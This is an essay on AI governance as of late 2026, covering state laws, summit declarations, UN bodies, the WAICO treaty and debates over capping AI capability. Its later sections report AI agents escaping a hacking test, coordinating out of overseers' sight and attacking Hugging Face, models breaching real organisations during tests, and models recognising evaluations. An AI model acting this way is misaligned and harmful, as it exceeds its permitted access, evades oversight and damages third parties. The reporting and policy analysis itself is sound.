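With no federal statute on frontier models, states have passed their own laws. Two Illinois statutes take the older approach of regulating how AI is used. One, from August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI in place of a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use AI for paperwork. The other, in effect since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants, and requires them to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing. Both statutes apply in the same way however capable the AI is.

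California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, regulates the developers themselves. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the same threshold as Biden's order, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Those developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain kinds of model behaviour, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it, and regularly send the state's Office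 of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models in-house. This last requirement covers more of what developers do internally than most of the European law does.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For companies large enough to face the heaviest duties, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so the publicity may matter more to them than the penalty.

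In 2024, California came closer to limiting what developers may release. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their most expensive models and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers from releasing frontier models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amendments removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The amended act is mostly a transparency law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for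 later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 developers do not yet have to follow it.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state statute, so the laws still bind developers until a judge blocks them or Congress overrides them.

### The summit declarations

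Outside these laws, much of the international effort has gone into summits. The first took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the EU endorsed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They committed to cooperate on identifying the risks, but the declaration did not oblige them to prevent any company from building anything.

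At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. On paper this is a capability limit of a sort, since what a model can do largely determines its risk. But each company sets its own thresholds, and no state can punish it for ignoring them.

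At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign.

Both supported the declaration at the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, as did China and the EU, according to *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026). Many headlines gave the total as 88 countries, but India's technology minister counted 86 countries and two international organisations in Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The two organisations were apparently the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency, since both appear on the partial list in The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). A few more supporters joined later, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a total of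 91 countries and organisations. About 118 countries took part in the summit, so some did not endorse the declaration.

CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the declaration's principles as voluntary. The preamble, reproduced by NewsX (2026), opens with a Sanskrit motto about welfare and happiness for all. It calls AI "an inflection point" and says AI will fulfil its promise only if all of humanity shares the benefits. The declaration's seven pillars include access to AI resources, trusted systems, economic growth, science, social empowerment and skills. The Bletchley summit had been mainly about the dangers of the most powerful models, but by the Delhi summit governments had turned to how poorer countries could get access to them.

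*El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026), in the Ecuadorian newspaper Expreso, attributes the United States' participation to the voluntary wording. It reports that 70 states had agreed by the Friday of the summit, and that 12 reluctant countries signed after negotiators extended the meeting by a day and added a clause clarifying that the guidelines were not binding. That makes 82 countries, but the headline gives 88, so the details may be off. The general story is still plausible and fits Washington's position before and since. It also suggests that fewer countries would have signed a binding version.

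### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel, has 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks and publish an annual report. The reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The United States nevertheless voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. Paraguay was the only other country to vote no, and 117 voted in favour.

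The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss the subject. It first met in July 2026. Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that the UN initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and that nobody there is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. The terms of reference support his view, since they give neither body power over a state or a company.

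Under the UN Charter, Security Council decisions can bind every member state, so the Council could in theory impose a limit on AI faster than any treaty conference. But each of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto such a decision.

On 23 September 2026 the council met to discuss AI during the General Assembly's annual gathering in New York. France, which held the council's rotating presidency that month, convened the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, briefed the members. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can run. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, also spoke. Arab News reported that Altman and Bengio both argued for international cooperation.

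The council first met to discuss the risks of AI in 2023, when China warned against letting the technology become a "runaway horse". Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, chaired another meeting on the subject in 2024. The 2026 meeting had more famous speakers and a more alarming message, but it was a briefing and produced no agreement.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Governments signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its seat. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that 29 countries signed that day.

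Eight more countries followed at the end of the month, among them Iran, Vietnam, Sudan and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa are among the largest.

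The 37 countries listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) do not include the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any EU country. Georgia is the only one of the 37 that has also signed the Council of Europe convention. If the two treaties take effect, they will bind almost entirely separate groups of countries.

The agreement is a treaty whose main purpose is to set up an organisation. According to Magliveras, who went through it article by article, its aims include wider access to AI, joint research, training for developing countries, and coordination of national rules and technical standards. It covers only civilian AI. Members also aim to address AI's risks together, but he describes no obligation to restrict a model or let inspectors into a laboratory. Members must pay annual contributions and give at least a year's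 notice before leaving.

Magliveras thinks WAICO might later make binding rules, perhaps as principles that its members agree to treat as law. Every member has a seat on its Council, which is supposed to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision can pass with the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and the quorum is two-thirds of all members. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and if only those 26 voted, 18 votes would be enough. A capability limit adopted this way would still need a clear legal basis in the agreement, and coordination of standards seems a weak one.

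The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, so very few countries might take the first decisions. Magliveras worries that with three members, two would make a quorum and one vote could carry a decision. That could happen only if the other member present abstained, because a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China had been the first to do so, as Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reported. The agreement then needed two more ratifications. These may come soon, since joining requires little of a country and may bring it training and technology.

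### Does anything in force cap capability?

Suppose again that a company builds a machine better than every human at every mental task. In Europe, it may do the research without permission, but if it sells the model there, it must notify the Commission, test the model and reduce the risks. In California, it must publish its framework and report on the risks of in-house use. In China, it needs the regulator's approval only when it opens the service to the public. The machine is legal in all three places, so the claim that no instrument in force limits how capable a machine may be is broadly right.

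There are two partial exceptions. The first is in the EU's AI Act, which allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and to fine a developer that refuses. If the Commission decided that a model was too dangerous because of what it could do, this power would act as a capability limit on the European market. But the Commission would have to act case by case, the Act sets no capability level at which it must do so, and the developer could keep the model running elsewhere.

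The second exception is in California, where a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework. For example, the state could seek a penalty if a company released a model that could guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent after its framework had ruled that out. Because each company writes its own limits, a cautious company is bound more tightly than a reckless one, which is roughly the opposite of what a regulator would want. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

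Some other rules restrict specific functions or inputs rather than capability itself. The EU bans the sale of AI systems that build facial recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet, but a far more intelligent system without that narrow function remains legal. American export controls restrict an input, the advanced chips that some foreign buyers can get, and do not apply to laboratories in the United States. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill from Sanders and Casar, would limit capability, but Congress has not passed it.

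The table gives the position in December 2026, except that the entry for WAICO is from early November.

| Instrument | Legal force | Who is bound | What is limited | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding, with fines since August 2026 | Developers that put models on the EU market | Conduct, with stricter duties presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal of the model |
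| Council of Europe convention | Treaty, not in force | Nobody yet; later the states and organisations that ratify | Government use of AI, and company conduct as each party chooses | None beyond monitoring by the parties |
| China's Interim Measures | Binding since August 2023 | Providers of generative AI to the public in mainland China | Content and conduct | Warnings, suspension, fines under other laws |
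| Illinois therapy and employment laws | Binding | People and firms offering therapy; employers | Use | Up to $10,000 per violation for therapy; discrimination remedies for employment |
| California frontier AI act | Binding since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties for those earning over $500 million | Conduct, including compliance with the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
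| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Conduct | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| US pre-release review | Voluntary | Nobody | Nothing; companies may offer models for examination | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nobody in law; six companies have made promises | Conduct | None |
| Summit declarations, Bletchley to Delhi | Soft law | Nobody in law | Nothing; shared principles | None |
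| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Bodies with no power to make rules | Nobody | Nothing; reports and discussion | None |
| WAICO agreement | Treaty, ratified by China and two ratifications short of entry into force | Nobody yet; later its member states | Nothing; cooperation and annual contributions | No penalty for building any kind of AI |

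## The case against any global limit

No law in force caps what an AI system can do, and the US government does not want an international body to impose one. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, according to Tulsa Today's *President Trump At The UN* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, repeated the line to the Security Council the next day. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States would not allow "any form of globalist regulation", Daily Sabah reported. Both men used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

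Kratsios had already taken this position in September 2025, when he told the Security Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*.

The administration does accept some cooperation, but it rejects a body or treaty that could make American developers stop. Kratsios said international dialogue was fine if it did not "drift towards global governance", according to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). In June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). The United States has also agreed with China to set up an incident channel.

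American officials have not laid out their case as a formal argument, but it seems to rest on five premises:

- Governments cannot regulate a technology they do not yet understand.
- Delay would forfeit large benefits.
- A limit would restrain the countries that obey it and help their rivals.
- Someone could capture or misuse a global regulator.
- National law and domestic expertise can handle the harms.

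The premises are fairly independent. Someone who worries about a captured regulator, for example, would still oppose one if governments understood AI perfectly.

### Regulating what nobody fully understands

"You cannot govern technology you do not understand," Kratsios told the Security Council, according to The Indian Express. He wanted the UN to share best practices so that each country could build its own expertise. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, has complained that many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams" and cannot keep up with AI. Treaties are also hard to correct, because changing one usually requires the parties to consent again.

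But regulators often act without knowing how a product works. The FDA approves drugs based on trial evidence, and scientists still debate exactly how paracetamol relieves pain. A law could similarly require an AI developer to show that its system is safe before going ahead, so uncertainty about its safety would count against the developer. This is harder with AI because people disagree about what a safety trial should measure, and some models can recognise when they are being tested.

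Waiting is also risky. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the dilemma that people can easily change a technology while it is new but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, whole industries depend on it. Kratsios's premise is a good argument against writing a detailed global code today, but a much weaker one against a short rule with thresholds that experts can revise.

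Trump made a similar point about waiting in his UN speech, though he was talking about Iran's nuclear programme. He said that problems left to fester "only become harder to solve".

### The price of delay

At APEC, Trump said he did not want to destroy the technology's "tremendous potential", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Helberg told a Washington summit in June that governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Kratsios calls the American approach "permissionless innovation", meaning companies can launch products without asking first.

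Nick Bostrom, who warned about the dangers of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014), makes a much stronger version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Everyone alive today will die without large advances in medicine, so a long delay would also lead to deaths. He concludes that people alive today might rationally accept quite a high risk of catastrophe, although he often favours a brief pause just before full deployment.

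Whether a delay would save lives overall depends on how many deaths advanced AI would prevent and how much the delay would lower the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. As a rough estimate, if AI would prevent 5% of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 3 million more deaths. To prevent as many expected deaths as it causes, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points (3 million ÷ 8.2 billion). If AI would prevent every death, the required reduction would be about 0.7 points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay.

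These reductions are small, so the argument for speed is weak if a year's delay makes AI safer. If researchers learn nothing useful during that year, or a less careful developer catches up, the delay causes deaths with no gain in safety. The harm from delay also depends on the type of limit. A cap on new frontier models would leave today's models in use, and hospitals and companies are still working out how to use them.

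### Would a limit help China?

Trump told the General Assembly that "whoever wins SI" wins, and claimed that the United States led China "by a lot". RedState's *Trump* (2026), a supportive commentary, backs up the claim of a lead by counting roughly 5,000 American data centres against 376 Chinese ones. The count is a poor measure because it treats a small server hall the same as a giant AI campus. But the worry about a limit applies to a lead of any size, because the lead would shrink and might disappear if American companies obeyed the limit and Chinese ones secretly ignored it.

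Restrictions can also help a rival by leading users to choose its models. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's runaway agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. A badly designed treaty could have the same effect, though those restrictions did not come from one.

All this is a strong argument against a limit that only the United States observes. A mutual limit could take effect only once China had also ratified it. It might preserve the American lead, though that would give China less reason to agree. The premise then depends on whether each side could detect cheating by the other.

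Another reply is that the first country to build superintelligence also loses if it cannot control the system. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told a House committee that the United States was in two races, one a familiar contest with China for commercial and military advantage and the other "humanity against time and our own creation" (Beall 2025). In his slogan, Trump assumes that the winner stays in charge, which people worried about loss of control doubt.

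### Who would control the regulator

Kratsios said in New Delhi that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control", according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. This may be the most serious of the five premises. An agency able to stop any large training run would need to watch data centres worldwide. Whoever controlled the agency could exempt their own projects or use the surveillance against political opponents. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government would make lasting tyranny more likely, because people would have no freer country to compare it with or flee to.

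Companies can also capture regulators. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for common rules, and they can afford compliance costs that might ruin a smaller competitor. This is a good reason to be careful about letting them draft the rules, though it does not make their warnings about AI false.

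But power may also become concentrated without a regulator. Altman told the Security Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" must not make the most important decisions about AI. If Trump is right that whoever wins the race wins everything, the race would give enormous power to one country, or perhaps one company. The danger from a regulator also depends on what it is allowed to do, since one that can only inspect and report has far less power to abuse than one that licenses every model.

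### National law

Kratsios told the council that the American people's representatives would regulate on their behalf, and that other countries should do the same for their own people. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he said the government had already worked with leading companies on testing new models, set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for cybersecurity flaws, and clarified how existing criminal law applies to harmful uses. Trump said the Justice Department would watch the technology closely.

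This could work reasonably well for fraud or chatbot-assisted hacking, where there is a culprit to prosecute afterwards. It works less well across borders. While the council was meeting, Australia's prime minister told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. Australia can pass its own laws, but it cannot send inspectors into an American laboratory without American consent. Prosecution after a general loss of control would also come too late to help anyone.

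The premise also requires national law to exist, but Congress has passed no statute on frontier models and the White House accord is voluntary. At a House hearing in January 2026, Democrats attacked Kratsios over the administration's campaign against state AI laws (Lima-Strong, 2026, *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*). The administration can fairly answer that one federal law would be easier to follow than fifty state laws, but until Congress passes one, most of the national alternative is only promised.

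Few other governments share the American position. Gold (2026) pointed out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that even Xi Jinping, China's president, sounds more cautious. According to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*, leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures before the General Assembly. At APEC, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". But being outnumbered does not make the United States wrong, and its Security Council veto and leading companies give its refusal unusual weight.

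### AI as a normal technology

Trump also dismissed the danger itself. He told the UN that the people predicting disaster from AI were the same ones who had said global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. Kovac (2026) noted in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* that Trump falsely calls climate change a hoax. The comparison is weak, since the people who warned the Security Council about AI included the heads of two companies that build it.

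Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a more careful case for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet. In their view, it may transform society, but over decades, and people can stay in control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several steps that people often treat as one: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Each step takes time. Factories needed roughly forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes can kill, as in medicine.

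They also doubt that superintelligence is a useful category. In their view, intelligence is not one quantity that a machine can simply have more of. They focus instead on power, the ability to change the world, which people have gained mostly through their tools. They therefore compare an AI system with people who have AI tools of their own. They think there are relatively few real-world tasks where such a system could outperform people by as much as chess programs do. On this view, a treaty banning superintelligence would target the wrong thing.

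Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead of limits, which means preparing society to absorb attacks and accidents whatever their source. In phishing, for example, criminals send emails that trick people into giving up their passwords. A criminal's request for a persuasive email can look the same to a model as a marketing department's, so mail filters and login systems are a better defence. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few approved companies because such restrictions are hard to enforce, concentrate power, and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies fails.

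The events of 2026 supported both sides. Delangue told the Security Council that AI had attacked his company and that the company had used AI to defend itself, which is an example of resilience. But the attacking agents had escaped from a test at OpenAI. Nobody had adopted them as a product, so the slow spread of AI through hospitals and factories offered no protection. If the main danger arises inside the laboratory, the decades that society takes to adopt a technology do little to reduce it.

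In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published an article in *Asterisk* magazine with members of the AI Futures Project, a small research group that expects superintelligence fairly soon. The two sides agreed that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure and that governments need a better view of what the companies are building. They also agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future, so a large part of their dispute is about timing.

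### How soon, and whether to wait

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", who have excellent forecasting records. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' figures imply, very roughly, a 40% chance by 2050.

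The AI Futures Project expects it much sooner. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows around the end of that year. The authors never treated that date as certain, and by late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, was saying "around 2030". That still leaves a gap of about twenty years.

The gap comes partly from definitions. The institute asks about AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while the project concentrates on AI that can automate coding and research. The project also relies more on recent trends, such as growth in the length of the longest tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. In April 2026 the project estimated that this length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Going from 16 hours to 2,048 hours,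 about a year of full-time work, takes seven doublings. That is 28 months if each doubling takes four months, or just over four years if each takes seven months.

The trend may not hold, and most of the tasks it is based on are tidier than those in a real job. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress, so 2050 looks a little late.

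If AGI is more than twenty years away, waiting does little harm, because diplomats could spend ten years learning what to limit and still have time to negotiate. If AGI arrives around 2030, waiting probably rules out a treaty. Even the Council of Europe's much milder convention was not in force two years after it opened for signature. The early date is also a problem for supporters of a treaty, because even talks that began tomorrow might finish too late.

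Nobody can settle which forecast is right in time to guide policy, so governments have to act under uncertainty. Someone who gives the early forecast only a one-in-five chance of being right might still want to start negotiating now, since talks take few resources and a government can walk out of them. Imposing a limit is a bigger step because it would forfeit benefits immediately. A government that prefers to wait could at least say what evidence would change its mind. Trump told the UN that law enforcement would rein things in "if we have to do that", which leaves open what would make it necessary.

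## The case for common standards without a ban

A government or company can oppose a fixed limit on how far AI development may go and still want every developer of powerful AI to pass the same tests, report its accidents and move slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Britain hold roughly this view, as do many countries that have no frontier developer of their own.

### What the Security Council heard

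When the council met on 23 September 2026, Amodei asked countries to forbid making biological weapons with AI, test models against common standards, get better at evaluating models and verifying the results, and set up an international system for reporting serious safety incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The first request restricts how AI is used and the others mostly govern conduct, so a country could accept all four and still let its companies build superintelligence.

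Altman was vaguer, arguing that governments accountable to the public should help make the big decisions and that nobody should be able to use the most powerful models "to impose their worldview on everyone else", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Bengio wanted more than either of them, urging governments to set up binding international frameworks. He also rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, calling the race "the product of choices".

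Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, asked for rigorous testing, for governments to be able to see what companies are doing, and for stronger defences against the incidents that testing will miss (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). His French counterpart, Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said the international community must now regulate AI (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*, 2026).

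Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly that he would use it to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. His office said Britain expects "full and total visibility" of new frontier models.

The G20 is a sensible place to seek common standards because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. The US government opposes global regulation but supported the voluntary Delhi declaration, so Britain could plausibly get agreement on a voluntary testing standard, though a binding one looks out of reach for now.

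Countries that mostly buy AI have their own reasons to want standards. The Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that African countries may bear a disproportionate share of the harm from fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs, although they build few of the models. Twenty countries and the EU, including Germany, Canada, South Africa and Singapore, have called for keeping AI under human control. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* points out that the United States, China and India did not join them.

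### Common tests

Most leading developers already test their models for dangerous abilities, but each uses its own methods. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), nine of the twelve leading companies have set thresholds at which a model warrants extra caution, but they share no common benchmark.

Common standards matter because small choices in a test can greatly change the result. Suppose a model breaks into a practice computer network in 3% of its attempts. A company that allows one attempt will report a 3% success rate, while one that allows 50 independent attempts and counts any success will report 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. Both figures are accurate, but the second is more relevant to the risk from an attacker who can keep retrying. A common standard would fix the tasks, the number of attempts and the tools the model may use, so that a regulator in one country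 could rely on a result from another.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A test of a finished model doesn't show whether the company trained it carefully or secured it properly. Amodei therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. They would report incidents, help examine the training process as well as the finished model, and check whether staff follow the company's announced safety practices. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

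Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, have had near-employee access at Anthropic since mid-October.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the idea but says the companies have not delivered the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. This problem would probably be worse in an international scheme, because a company that hesitates to show its training methods to six researchers from California will be much more reluctant to show them to a team that includes officials from a rival country.

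Evaluators also need some independence from the company that gives them access. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework would require large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would set up a system to rate and assign evaluators so that companies could not choose the most lenient one.

### Incident reports

Under the same Anthropic framework, developers would have 15 days to report a serious security incident to a government agency. An international version would pass the warning to other countries. This is probably the easiest standard to agree on, because two governments can disagree about superintelligence and still both want to know when an AI agent escapes human control. Law professor Lee (2026) suggests in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* that emergency mechanisms such as the planned US–China incident channel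 may be the minimum common ground.

A reporting duty has a gap, because it starts only when the developer notices something. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked its systems. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A good system would therefore take reports from victims as well as developers and help match their reports.

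### Certifying countries instead of companies

Countries need some pressure to enforce common standards. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues (2023) proposed applying it through trade. An international body would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and certify countries whose regulators enforce them. Licensing individual companies or models would remain the job of national regulators. Member countries would refuse imports that incorporate AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries inputs such as advanced chips.

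The model comes partly from aviation, where countries agree on safety standards and each one supervises its own airlines. In 2021 the American aviation regulator found that its Mexican counterpart fell short of the international standards. Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until the Mexican regulator met the standards again in 2023. This gave the airlines a strong reason to want a better regulator at home, even if they had done nothing wrong themselves.

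Tarvia, an invented country, has cheap electricity and several large data centres that train models for foreign clients. The international body requires incident reports, safety tests before large training runs, and a regulator that can enter data centres. Tarvia has copied these rules into its law, but the auditors find that its regulator has four employees and has never inspected anything. They refuse the certificate and give Tarvia a year to fix the problem.

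Tarvia does nothing, since lax supervision helps it attract business. After a year, the members stop buying its AI services and products that contain them, and their chip makers stop supplying its data centres. If Tarvia was exporting $4 billion of AI services a year, three-quarters of it to members, it loses $3 billion a year, while a competent regulator might cost $60 million. The data-centre owners who used to oppose inspectors now lobby the government to hire some, and Tarvia applies again.

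The scheme works on Tarvia because it is small and sells abroad. If the uncertified country is the United States, members would have to give up many of the best models, and they could hardly threaten to withhold chips that American companies design. A country that trains models only for its own use would also lose much less than Tarvia did. Customs officers would have trouble telling whether a car or a piece of accounting software was built with uncertified AI. Since the scheme covers only civilian AI, a government could avoid it by moving a project into its defence ministry.

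A group of medium-sized countries could still try part of this without the United States. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits. Putting pressure directly on companies seems more realistic than boycotting the whole American industry, because a company can comply even if its government refuses to join an agreement.

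In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, published on the law and policy site Just Security, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that the warnings from company heads demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* on the same site, argue that rules can constrain the process of developing and deploying frontier AI in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit. With rules of this kind, treaty drafters can specify what a developer must do without first defining how intelligent a machine may be.

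### The 2026 incidents and the call to slow down

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking governments to pace frontier AI development. Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders confirm it, and that it does not mean halting training or technical progress.

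He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the research that produces more capable AI, which is the start of recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board during a test of hacking skills, and that about 700 joined the attack. Anthropic's models also broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

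Amodei accepts that the Hugging Face attack did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast could easily be wrong. The incidents are better evidence that more than one leading company failed to contain its own agents. These agents escaped from tests, which is a problem for supporters of testing. A rule that requires more testing of dangerous abilities should therefore specify how to isolate the tests.

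People have called for slowing AI down since at least 2023, but Amodei thinks the early calls made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of that work, before models reach critical levels of capability, would greatly reduce the risk.

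His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators. Without them, nobody could check the later promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law frowns on rivals who agree to slow down together.
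3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

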